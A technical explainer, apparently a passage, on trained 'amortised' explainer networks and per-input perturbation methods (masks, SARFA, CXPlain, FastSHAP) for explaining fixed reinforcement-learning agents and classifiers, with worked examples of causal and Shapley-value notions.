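# Trained explainer networks: fast causal explanations for an agent that is not retrained

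## Two ways to explain a fixed agent

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with explaining the behaviour of trained agents. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game from its frames or works a car's pedals based on camera images. By trial and error, using a numerical reward, it learns a policy, which is the rule that maps observations to actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy gives every action a probability. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes the state, which is the agent's full situation, from the observation, which is the partial information the agent receives. A single frame of Pong, for example, is only an observation because it shows where the ball is but not how fast it is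 moving.

For hard problems the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why it pressed "left". Researchers often ask a narrower question instead, which is what parts of the observation the action depended on. A common answer is a saliency map, a picture of the observation with the important regions highlighted. The map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the decision depends on, but an unfaithful map can still look very convincing.

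Designers can build explanations into an agent by giving it an attention module, a component that weights the regions of the image, and then displaying those weights. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that this requires altering the agent and retraining it, so it does not work for an agent that has finished training or whose structure cannot change. These limits are common. The agent may already be running in a product, or it may belong to another company that answers queries but does not share the model weights. Even an owner who is free to retrain may not want to. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), an early version of the paper that introduced an explainer called VisionMask, warns that retraining may compromise the agent's integrity and performance. Retraining also produces a different agent,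 so an explanation of its decisions is weak evidence about the original agent's decisions.

The agent's weights and structure stay fixed, so the explanation has to come from outside the agent. One can either compute it from scratch for each observation or train a separate network, an explainer, to produce it.

### A mask for each image, or a network that makes masks

The best-matched pair of examples comes from image classification, where two groups worked on the problem in parallel in 2017. The same mathematics applies to an agent, with an action in place of the class.

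Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest part of an image whose deletion stops the classifier from recognising the object. Their tool is a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). "Deleting" a pixel here means blurring it, or replacing it with noise or a constant colour. Write $\Phi(x,m)$ for the edited version of image $x$, and $f_c$ for the classifier's score for class $c$. What they call the deletion game is then

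$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\ \lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x,m)).$$

The first term grows with the amount deleted, and the second is the remaining score. In a companion "preservation game", the goal is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high. Fong and Vedaldi solve these problems by gradient descent, starting afresh for each image with a circular mask in the middle and adjusting it over 300 steps.

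Gradient descent readily finds masks that satisfy the formula without explaining anything. In one example, the mask should have deleted a pole but instead added sharp, unnatural artefacts to the sky, which made the classifier fail just as thoroughly. To avoid this, the method optimises a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarges it, penalises ragged masks, and randomly shifts the mask's position slightly.

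Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, kept the mask and changed what they optimised. Their loss for a single mask has four terms, and the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the balance between them:

$$L(m;x,c)=\alpha\,TV(m)+\beta\,AV(m)-\log f_c(\Phi(x,m))+\gamma\,f_c(\Phi(x,1-m))^{\delta}.$$

$TV$ sums the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which keeps the mask smooth, and $AV$ is its average value, which keeps it small. The third term is low when the classifier can still recognise the class from the kept region. The fourth is low when it cannot do so from everything else. One could minimise this loss for each image separately, much as Fong and Vedaldi do with theirs. Dabkowski and Gal minimise it over the weights $\theta$ of a network $g_\theta$ that takes an image and a class and outputs a mask:

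$$m^*(x)=\arg\min_{m} L(m;x,c)\qquad\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(g_\theta(x_i,c_i);x_i,c_i\big)$$

The left side shows a per-input explanation, which needs a new search for every $x$. The right side shows a single long search over $N$ training images, after which each new explanation takes one pass through $g_{\theta^*}$. Researchers call this an amortised explanation because the computation used in training is spread over all later explanations. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023), a survey, divides the field in the same way and notes that amortised methods take constant time per explanation. Whether training saves computation overall depends on how many explanations are needed.

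Training used 250,000 images. The finished network no longer needs the classifier and handles more than a hundred images a second on a standard graphics card. But it is specific to the classifier it was trained with, so Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masking network for each of their three ImageNet classifiers.

Getting the network to explain anything took some care. At first it ignored the class it received and simply masked the dominant object, which made it an object detector. The fix was to supply a false class 30% of the time and penalise any mask at all in those cases. Dabkowski and Gal also varied the filler for deleted regions at random, half the time a blur and half the time a noisy flat colour, so that the network could not tune its masks to one kind of deletion. They concede that it could in theory still learn masks that score well by trickery. (A related fault, in which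 the explainer signals the decision through its choice of pixels, goes by the name of encoding.)

What does the single pass give up? The natural measure is the amortisation gap, the difference between the loss of the network's mask and the loss of the best mask for that one image:

$$\text{gap}(x)=L\big(g_{\theta^*}(x,c);x,c\big)-\min_{m}L(m;x,c).$$

The term "amortisation gap" comes from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which studies generative models where a network estimates parameters that could also be optimised separately for each data point. The paper distinguishes this gap from the approximation gap, the error that remains even after individual optimisation because the permitted answers are too limited. Similarly, a 28-by-28 mask is too coarse to fit a thin pole closely, however long the search runs. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) recommends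 analysing the amortisation gap in most settings where a network replaces an optimiser.

By construction, the gap is never negative, yet Dabkowski and Gal report that their network beat the per-image masks. They drew the tightest box around each saliency map and counted an error when it overlapped too little with a box that people had drawn around the object. Their network had an error of 36.9%, against 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks on the same classifier. Dabkowski and Gal's explanation is that a mask optimised for one image overfits to it, whereas a network that has to serve every image has less room for solutions that work on only one image. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) makes a similar argument for generative models, where limiting the capacity of the amortised network can prevent overfitting.

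This may well be right, but the comparison does not establish it. The two methods minimise different losses, since the deletion game has no term for preservation, and neither loss measures box overlap. Box overlap is also an easy test, since a fixed box in the centre of every image has an error of 46.3%. Worse, it rewards a map for locating the object rather than what the classifier used. Dabkowski and Gal themselves imagine a classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow and fail the test. They also use a more relevant measure, which crops the image to the salient box and feeds the crop back to the classifier. Their network does well on it, but they give no figure for the per-image masks.

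### Blurring patches of a game screen

The standard per-input methods for game agents are simpler than either of these. They involve no optimisation, only a large number of small experiments.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, take the current frame, blur a small patch around one pixel, and run the agent on the altered frame with all earlier frames unchanged. Then they compare the agent's logits, the raw scores for each action before their conversion into probabilities. The saliency of location $(i,j)$ is half the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

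$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I'_{ij})\rVert^2.$$

They repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction. A single map for an 80-by-80 frame therefore requires about 256 altered frames.

They also tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed an expert's most likely move, and trained one set of agents with these hints and a control set with random values in their place. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed the difference clearly in all three games. Among 31 students who watched both kinds play Breakout, the share who picked the control agent as the more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. This is good evidence, but it shows only that the method can find a cue when the agent relies on it heavily.

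The squared distance has a weakness in that it lumps all actions together. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so the older method marks it as salient. A black pawn on c6 causes a different problem, because removing it makes an alternative bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the chosen move.

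Their method, SARFA, corrects for both. It starts from the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward for each action, and converts them into shares $P$ that sum to one. For the chosen action $\hat a$, with $s$ the original position and $s'$ the altered one, it computes the drop $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$. If all moves lose value together, as with the queen, the shares hardly move and $\Delta p$ is small. Next it leaves out $\hat a$, recomputes the shares among the remaining actions, and measures how far they have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard distance between probability distributions. With $K=1/(1+D)$ the final score is the harmonic mean

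$$S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p},$$

which is low if either ingredient is low. The pawn gets a low score because its removal reshuffles the other moves.

Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty club-level players. The players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map, 72.41% with SARFA's maps, 40.84% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.60% with those of Iyer and colleagues. The paper's text describes this last method as marginally better than no map, but its table shows the opposite. Players therefore did worse with two of the three kinds of map than with none. But the study measures how much the maps help people solve puzzles, and a map that highlights the pieces in the winning combination is a useful hint whether or not Stockfish's choice depended on those pieces.

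In the 2025 version of *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that both methods perturb one local region at a time and ignore what regions do jointly, so overlaying the finished map on the frame may not reproduce the agent's action. RISE, one of the methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), partly addresses this by applying many random masks, each of which hides several regions at once. Zuo and colleagues still used Greydanus's method and SARFA as baselines, so both remain relevant.

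### Three levels of access

These methods differ in how much access to the agent they need. Query access means seeing only the agent's outputs. SARFA needs only query access, but the outputs must include a value for every legal move, not just the chosen action.

Gradient access means being able to differentiate through the agent, that is, to compute how its output would change with tiny changes in its input. Fong and Vedaldi call their classifier a "black box" because their method does not depend on its architecture, but they still compute its gradient a few hundred times. Dabkowski and Gal need gradients only during training. VisionMask also passes gradients through the frozen agent while the explainer is trained, but afterwards needs the agent only to supply an observation and an action. An explainer therefore has separate access requirements for training and for use, and the training requirement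 is usually stricter.

Activation access means reading the agent's internal states and, for some purposes, overwriting them. Greydanus and colleagues tried a small version of this by shrinking the agent's memory vector by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball met the paddle. They call the result preliminary, since the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

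### What "causal" means

The word "causal" has several meanings in this field, and a toy example shows how much they differ. An agent controls a car's brake and applies it if the camera image contains a car ahead or a red light. Clouds don't affect its decision. The current image contains a car ahead, a red light and a cloud, and the agent brakes. Suppose we can cleanly delete any of the three from the image.

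Delete them one at a time and nothing happens. Without the car the light is enough, and without the light the car is enough, so the scores are 0, 0, 0. This is the counterfactual test of causation, which Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces to David Hume and David Lewis: the effect occurs with the cause and would not have occurred without it. When two causes are each enough, the test misses both. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller argues that it biases interpretability research in a predictable way. A method that blurs one patch at a time is exposed to exactly this. (In a real network the score for braking might dip a little with one cue gone, so the map would be faint and not blank.)

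Shapley values, which come from game theory, get around the problem by averaging. Start with none of the features visible, reveal them one by one, and note how much each adds to the output when it appears. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ for the agent's output when only the set $S$ is visible, and $n$ features in all,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

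The car adds 1 when it appears before the light and 0 when it appears after. In the formula, the empty set contributes 1/3 and the set containing only the cloud contributes 1/6, so the car gets 1/2. The light also gets 1/2 and the cloud gets 0.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) defines a minimal sufficient subset as a set of features that yields the same output on its own, while no smaller part of it does. Here there are two such subsets, the car alone and the light alone. Many explainers of this type return just one, so a user who sees only "car" will not learn that the light alone would also make the agent brake. Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game instead selects both features, because the agent releases the brake only when both are deleted. Dabkowski and Gal's combined loss also favors a mask containing both. If the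 mask keeps only the car, the discarded part still contains a red light and the fourth term is large, whereas adding the light to the mask adds almost no area.

For comparison, a second agent brakes only when there is both a car and a red light. The scores below are in the order car, light, cloud.

| | Brakes for car OR light | Brakes for car AND light |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one feature at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
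| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Smallest set that keeps the brake on | either cue alone | both cues |
| Smallest set whose deletion releases the brake | both cues | either cue alone |

Two agents that follow very different rules can have the same Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues show this with toy models of film and beer reviews, and suggest reading Shapley values and sufficient subsets together. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which brings 26 explanation methods under one framework, nevertheless calls the Shapley value the most complete summary of how a model works, though considerably slower to compute than the fastest alternatives. It may be the most complete summary of average influence, but someone who wants to know whether the agent would still brake at an empty red light needs a different kind of explanation.

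Granger causality is a looser notion from the study of time series, in which a cause is something that helps predict its effects. Shi and colleagues adapt it to agents by counting a set of features as causal if removing them makes predictions of the agent's actions worse in total over a sequence of steps. In the single image above, removing the car doesn't make the prediction worse. But a whole drive will include moments with a car and no red light, when predictions do get worse without the car, so the car counts as causal.

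All of these tests edit only the image. A structural causal model also covers the road, using a set of equations for how each variable arises from the others. Suppose the car ahead has stopped because of a red light. If the real light turned green, that car would drive off and the agent would not brake. If the light were deleted only from the image, the car would still be there and the agent would brake. Both answers are correct, but the first is about the traffic and the second is about the policy, and masking the image cannot give the first. The drawback, as Shi and colleagues note about earlier work on agents, is that someone had to provide the causal structure in advance.

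Researchers can also intervene inside the network. In activation patching, as Mueller describes it, they run the model on an altered input and store one component's activation. Then they run the original input with that stored value pasted in and measure how the output changes. Access to activations doesn't solve the problem of overdetermination. For example, our first agent might have one internal unit for cars and another for red lights, both feeding a brake unit. If researchers paste in the car unit's value from an empty road, the agent still brakes because the light unit is active.

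It also introduces a difficulty, because one event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a patch of the image can change an internal unit, and that unit can change the action, even though the patch makes no difference to the action.

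## CXPlain: learning from scores computed in advance

Dabkowski and Gal's masking network learns from gradients that pass through the classifier it explains. A simpler way to train an explainer is to explain a few thousand inputs with a slow method, store the results, and train a network to predict them. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it needs no more access to the explained model than the slow method does. In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) use one of the simplest slow methods, hiding one feature at a time.

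### From hidden features to a trained explainer

Take a model $f$, an input $X$ with $p$ features, and the correct answer $y$. Schwab and Karlen run the model on the whole input and record its error under a loss $\mathcal{L}$, such as cross-entropy for a classifier. Then they hide feature $i$, by setting it to zero or to its average over the dataset, and record the error again. The feature's raw score is the increase, which they turn into a share of the total:

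$$\Delta\varepsilon_i=\mathcal{L}\big(y,f(X\setminus\{i\})\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(y,f(X)\big),\qquad \omega_i=\frac{\Delta\varepsilon_i}{\sum_j\Delta\varepsilon_j}.$$

The explainer sees only $X$ and outputs $p$ positive numbers $\hat a_i$ that also sum to one. Training brings these close to the stored shares by minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the $N$ training inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\sum_{i}\omega_i(X_l)\,\log\frac{\omega_i(X_l)}{\hat a_i(X_l)}.$$

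Computing the labels takes $N(p+1)$ runs of the model. Hiding a single pixel of a large image rarely changes the model's output, so Schwab and Karlen hide square blocks instead, 2 by 2 pixels for small images of digits and 16 by 16 for photographs. Both sizes give 196 blocks per image, so each training image takes 197 runs. The method doesn't need gradients. In one demonstration it explains a random forest, a vote among 64 decision trees, that classifies tweets as positive or negative.

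If a misleading feature pushes the model into a mistake, hiding it lowers the error measured against the correct answer, so its score is negative. This makes the scores hardest to interpret on mistakes, which are often what people most want explained. Negative scores can also push the shares outside the range from 0 to 1, and the formula as written does not prevent this. An agent also usually has no correct action to compare with. The natural substitute is the action it chose. With cross-entropy, $\Delta\varepsilon_i$ is then the drop in that action's log-probability when feature $i$ is hidden. Negative scores can still occur, but they now clearly mean that the feature counted against the action.

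### What the causal claim covers

Schwab and Karlen use "causal" in Granger's sense, which assumes that the available variables include everything relevant and that the cause comes before the effect. Observational data generally cannot confirm either assumption. They argue that both hold for a deterministic model, because its inputs precede its output and nothing else influences the output.

This is a good argument for an image classifier, but for an agent that carries a memory from frame to frame, it works only if the memory counts as one of the features. TSCI, covered in a later section, applies the Granger test to sequences instead of single inputs. Schwab and Karlen state that their scores are causal only in the sense that they measure how much each input improved the model's predictions, and that the scores don't imply any causal relationship in the real world.

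For the agent that brakes for either a car or a red light, the method finds nothing, like any test that deletes one feature at a time. All three raw scores are zero, so the normalisation divides zero by zero. If a real network gave raw scores of 0.01 for the car, 0.01 for the light and 0 for the cloud, the shares would be 1/2, 1/2 and 0. These look sensible, but an agent that needs both cues gets the same shares from much larger scores, and meaningless numerical noise would produce shares that look just as confident. The user can't tell these cases apart from the shares because the division discards the total of the raw scores.

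### Experiments and error bars

The main experiments used two binary classifiers, one that tells 8s from 3s and one that tells gorillas from zebras. Schwab and Karlen had each explainer rank the pixels of 100 test images, masked the top 10% (digits) or 30% (photographs), and measured how far the classifier's log odds fell. The main competitors were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from such copies. On the photographs, CXPlain beat LIME, the best of the others (p < 0.01). On the digits, it performed about as well as DeepSHAP, a faster variant of SHAP for neural networks. CXPlain also did significantly better on the digits when its explainer was a U-net, a network designed for marking out regions of images, than when it was a plain multilayer network.

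The test somewhat favours CXPlain, because the explainer learns which blocks make the classifier perform worse when hidden, and the test hides the top-ranked pixels and measures how much worse it performs. LIME and SHAP are designed to estimate different quantities. Schwab and Karlen note that LIME and SHAP highlighted the wall behind a gorilla, while CXPlain concentrated on the animal. They rightly call this judgement subjective, since the classifier may have been using the wall.

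Training the photograph explainer took 372 seconds on one graphics card, once the labels were ready. It was then far faster than LIME and SHAP, which used 10,000 altered copies per image. But computing CXPlain's own scores directly takes only 197 runs per image, so the speedup over that calculation is much smaller. The explainer also works without the correct answer, which the direct calculation needs and a deployed classifier usually lacks.

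CXPlain's more distinctive contribution is an error bar for each score. Schwab and Karlen build a bootstrap ensemble by sampling $M$ new training sets from the original, with replacement, and training an explainer on each. The median of the $M$ outputs is the score, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% interval. If the intervals are informative, wider ones should go with larger errors. They tested this on 100 test digits by comparing each interval's width with the gap between the pixel's rank according to the explainer and its true rank according to masking. With five explainers, the correlation was already significantly higher than with random widths, and with a hundred it was higher still.

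They ran this check only on the 2.5% of pixels with the largest true effect, so it doesn't show whether a wide interval would flag an unimportant pixel that the explainer wrongly highlights. The ensemble also can't detect a fault in the scores, because every member learns from the same kind of label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, still lists a principled treatment of uncertainty as an open problem, including what a distribution over scores should mean.

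### How good do the stored scores have to be?

CXPlain can train on exact labels because its scores take little computation. Exact Shapley values for 196 image patches would need $2^{196}$ runs per image, so an explainer for them has to train on estimates. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that random errors in these estimates do surprisingly little harm, despite the risk that the network will learn them along with the values.

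Write $a(x)$ for the exact scores, $\tilde a(x)$ for a random estimate of them, $\bar a(x)$ for the average of that estimate over its randomness, and $g(x)$ for the explainer's output. For a fixed input, expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g-\tilde a\rVert^2=\lVert g-\bar a\rVert^2+2\,\big\langle g-\bar a,\ \mathbb{E}[\bar a-\tilde a]\big\rangle+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde a-\bar a\rVert^2 .$$

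The middle term is zero because $\tilde a$ averages to $\bar a$. The last term is the variance of the estimate, which does not depend on the explainer. If the estimate is unbiased, so that $\bar a=a$, the expected loss on noisy labels equals the loss on exact labels plus a constant, so the same explainer minimizes both.

For example, the car's Shapley value for the braking agent is 1/2, but an estimate from one random ordering of the features is either 0 or 1, with equal odds. If the explainer is trained on these estimates as labels and outputs $g$, its expected squared loss is $\tfrac12g^2+\tfrac12(1-g)^2=(g-\tfrac12)^2+\tfrac14$. This is smallest when $g=\tfrac12$, the correct Shapley value, even though no label equals 1/2.

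The derivation concerns the expected loss, but a real training set is finite, so a large enough network could memorise one noisy label per input without learning the underlying scores. The method works to the extent that similar inputs have similar scores, because fitting them together then averages out the errors in their labels. Noise also slows training. For a linear explainer, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps but grows with the variance of the labels.

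CXPlain's divergence tolerates noise in the same way, since the part that depends on the explainer is linear in the labels. But normalising noisy raw scores would give biased shares even if the raw scores were unbiased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

Bias is the real danger. Let $L$ be the explainer's mean squared error against the exact scores, $\tilde L$ its error against the noisy labels, $N$ the average variance of the labels, and $B$ their average squared bias. The bound in *Stochastic Amortization* amounts to

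$$\Big|\sqrt{\tilde L-N}-\sqrt{B}\Big|\ \le\ \sqrt{L}\ \le\ \sqrt{\tilde L-N}+\sqrt{B}.$$

If training goes perfectly, $\tilde L$ falls to $N$ and the true error $L$ equals $B$. The explainer has then learned the average of the estimates, which is the wrong function, and more data of the same kind will not help. Covert and colleagues tried three sources of labels on an image classifier. Explainers worked when trained on labels from permutation sampling, which is unbiased, or from KernelSHAP, the standard sampling version of SHAP, whose bias shrinks as samples accumulate. SGD-Shapley, whose bias is too large to ignore, produced a poor explainer, as expected from the theory.

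KernelSHAP needed 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image to match the explainers' error, although the explainers' labels used about a tenth as many. A stricter comparison gave both approaches the same total computation. KernelSHAP alone used 2,440 samples per image, while the explainer's labels used 2,257 and the remaining computation went to training. The explainer had the lower error at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size. FastSHAP, which trains without precomputed scores and is covered in the next section, did about as well with the same computation.

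Covert and colleagues found LIME and Banzhaf values (similar to Shapley values but with different weights) harder to imitate, because the size of those scores varies a lot between inputs. They also concede that it is hard to predict how much computation the labels will need for a given accuracy.

### Five thousand restaurant reviews

For text, computing each input's explanation separately can be unstable and slow. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on the same reviews, changing only the random seed. The model being explained was BERT, a 2018 language model, adapted to judge whether a Yelp review is positive. With 200 samples per review, a common setting, the word rankings from two runs had an average correlation of only 0.16. With 8,000 samples, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review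 took two minutes. The most stable method they tried, which averages over 25 random orderings of the words, reached 0.84 and took about three minutes per review.

Yang and colleagues used this last method to label their training data, then trained a second BERT to predict the scores. The results below are rank correlations with the 25-ordering scores, which stand in for exact Shapley values. They cover the reviews and MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

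| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The explainer takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, compared with 33 seconds for KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples on Yelp. The paper's text ranks the explainer below that KernelSHAP setting, but its figures support this only on MNLI and put the explainer ahead on Yelp. When the authors masked the top-ranked words and measured the drop in the classifier's accuracy, the explainer did better than KernelSHAP with 200 samples but worse than the slower settings.

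About 5,000 labelled reviews were enough for good performance. At three minutes per review, computing the labels takes about 255 hours on one graphics card. Given the result about unbiased noise, fewer orderings per review would probably have worked.

The explainer always gives the same explanation for the same text, which Yang and colleagues count as an advantage over sampling. However, the explanation still depends partly on randomness in training, which a user with only one explainer won't see. On Yelp, two explainers trained on the same labels with different seeds had a rank correlation of 0.76, and two trained on different 10% samples of the data had a rank correlation of 0.40.

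The explainer worked fairly well on new text. On film reviews, with the same fixed classifier, its scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with the reference scores. KernelSHAP with 100 samples reached 0.46 and took about 90 times longer. Yang and colleagues still advise checking the explainer before relying on it for new kinds of text.

### Spending computation where the explainer is weak

An average correlation of 0.61 can include many good explanations and some terrible ones. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a lukewarm pizza review that a classifier judged negative. The trained explainer missed "not amazing", which mattered according to the reference scores, and highlighted "Better than", which did not. The paper's method finds such inputs automatically and computes a fresh explanation only for them.

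They test two ways of finding them. One trains 20 explainers with different random seeds and measures how much their outputs vary, much like CXPlain's ensemble but with a single number for the whole input. The other trains an additional network to predict the explainer's squared error, using sampled explanations as the reference. Either way each input gets an uncertainty $s(x)$. The user chooses a coverage $\alpha$, the share of inputs that should get the cheap explanation, and a calibration set supplies the threshold $t_\alpha$ that achieves it. With $g$ for the explainer and $M$ for a sampled explanation, the output is

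$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=\begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } s(x)\le t_\alpha,\\ \lambda\,g(x)+(1-\lambda)\,M(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second line keeps part of the explainer's answer even after that answer fails the test, which makes sense because the fresh computation $M$ is noisy too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues group the calibration inputs by uncertainty and choose the $\lambda$ for each group that minimises the squared distance to a second sampled explanation. If the two sampled explanations are unbiased and independent, $\lambda$ is roughly $V/(V+E)$, where $V$ is the variance of $M$ and $E$ is the explainer's squared error, so the explainer gets more weight when $M$ is noisier.

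Detection worked well on three of four datasets. The table gives the squared distance from high-quality Shapley values, first over all inputs and then over the half the method rated most reliable.

| Dataset | All inputs | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News (article sharing) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

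With this method, the rejected half of the Toxigen explanations has an average error of about 0.057, eight times that of the accepted half. On News, the method hardly separates good explanations from bad. For the two text classifiers, the network that predicts errors does almost as well as an oracle that uses the true error of every explanation.

On two of the datasets, the sampled explanations were worse on average than the explainer's. Substituting them therefore increased the error, while the weighted mixture reduced it. The worst explanations also improved. With fresh computation for 20% of the Yelp reviews, the worst 4% of explanations had a better rank correlation than the worst 10% had before. All these comparisons measure closeness to Shapley values, so they would not reveal an input on which Shapley values themselves are misleading.

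Yang and colleagues had already tried a version without the detector, in which every explanation starts from the explainer's scores and adds a few random orderings. On Yelp, with two orderings, the correlation was 0.64 when starting from the explainer's scores and 0.52 without them. With five orderings, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.69, so the explainer's scores help most when there are few orderings.

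More recent work has developed both halves of the idea. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explainer for image classifiers and lets the user refine its output with a few further steps on each image. Without refinement, the explainer's total computation, including 4.5 hours of training on four graphics cards, falls below that of a per-input method called ViT-CX after about 19,000 images. Refining every image with three steps raises that number to about 52,000. *GRAIL* (2026), an explainer for time series such as heartbeats, replaces a 17.9-second calculation with a single pass that is about a thousand times faster, and loses quality only on synthetic data with little signal. A detector should help most when losses are confined to one kind of input, as they are here.

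Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the detector to the explained model instead. Before computing any explanation, they estimate the model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little similar training data. They then explain confident predictions with a method that takes little compute and uncertain ones with a method that takes more. Alternatively, they leave the uncertain predictions unexplained, arguing that any method would give a fragile explanation. If the uncertainty estimate takes $m$ runs of the model, an explanation takes $d$ runs, and the user skips a fraction $\nu$ of inputs, the compute needed relative to explaining every input is $m/d+(1-\nu)$. With 50 runs for the estimate, 5,000 for the explanation and 30% of inputs skipped, that is 0.71.

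Higher uncertainty went with less stable explanations across four tabular datasets and five types of model, and also in experiments on images of tomato leaves. But Mikriukov and colleagues tested only per-input methods. With a trained explainer, both the agent and the explainer can be unreliable, and not necessarily on the same inputs. A rare situation may appear many times in the agent's training but never in the smaller sample of play used to train the explainer. The agent's uncertainty would then be low, so the gate would pass the input to the explainer, even though the explainer is least reliable on such inputs.

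## FastSHAP: when a trained explainer pays for itself

An explainer can learn from stored scores only after someone has computed them, and even rough estimates of Shapley values take many runs of the model per input. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) train an explainer without using any exact or estimated Shapley values. Each training step hides a random part of an input, runs the model on the rest, and adjusts the explainer slightly. This is possible because Shapley values are also the solution to a fitting problem.

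### Shapley values as a best fit

Suppose we give every feature a number and use the numbers to predict the model's output when only some features are visible. The prediction starts from the output with everything hidden and adds the numbers of the visible features. Unless the features act independently, no choice of numbers gets every subset right. Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988 that the Shapley values have the smallest weighted squared error among all choices with the correct total:

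$$\phi=\arg\min_{a}\sum_{S}p(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}a_i\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{d}a_i=v(\text{all})-v(\emptyset).$$

As before, $v(S)$ is the output when only the set $S$ is visible, and $d$ is the number of features. The sum leaves out the empty and the full set. The weights, called the Shapley kernel, are

$$p(S)\propto\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

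which favours very small and very large subsets. With 196 image patches, about 17% of the weight falls on subsets that show a single patch or hide a single patch.

We can check this on the agent that brakes for a car or a red light. It has $d=3$ features (car, light and cloud), so all six subsets get the same weight. By symmetry the car and the light get the same number $a$, which leaves $1-2a$ for the cloud. The six squared errors add up to $2(1-a)^2+2(1-2a)^2+2a^2$, which is smallest at $a=\tfrac12$. The car and the light therefore get 1/2 each and the cloud gets 0, the same as averaging over all orders.

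Even the best fit is poor here. When only the car is visible, the fitted values predict 1/2, but the agent brakes fully. The agent that needs both cues has the same fitted values, so the prediction is again 1/2, but that agent doesn't brake at all when only the car is visible. Everything that distinguishes the two agents is in the errors of the fit, which a list of Shapley values leaves out.

KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for each input. Each time, it draws a new sample of subsets from $p$, runs the model on each subset, and computes the numbers that best fit the sample. These numbers approach the Shapley values as the sample grows.

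### One fit for all inputs

FastSHAP replaces the numbers $a$ with the output of a network $\phi_\theta(x,y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the class (or, for an agent, the action), and averages the same squared error over inputs, classes and subsets:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\Big[\Big(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_{\theta,i}(x,y)\Big)^2\Big].$$

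Each training step adds up the explainer's scores for the visible features and compares the sum with the actual change in the model's output. One comparison gives little information about any single feature, but the errors average out over many steps, much as they do for an explainer trained on noisy scores.

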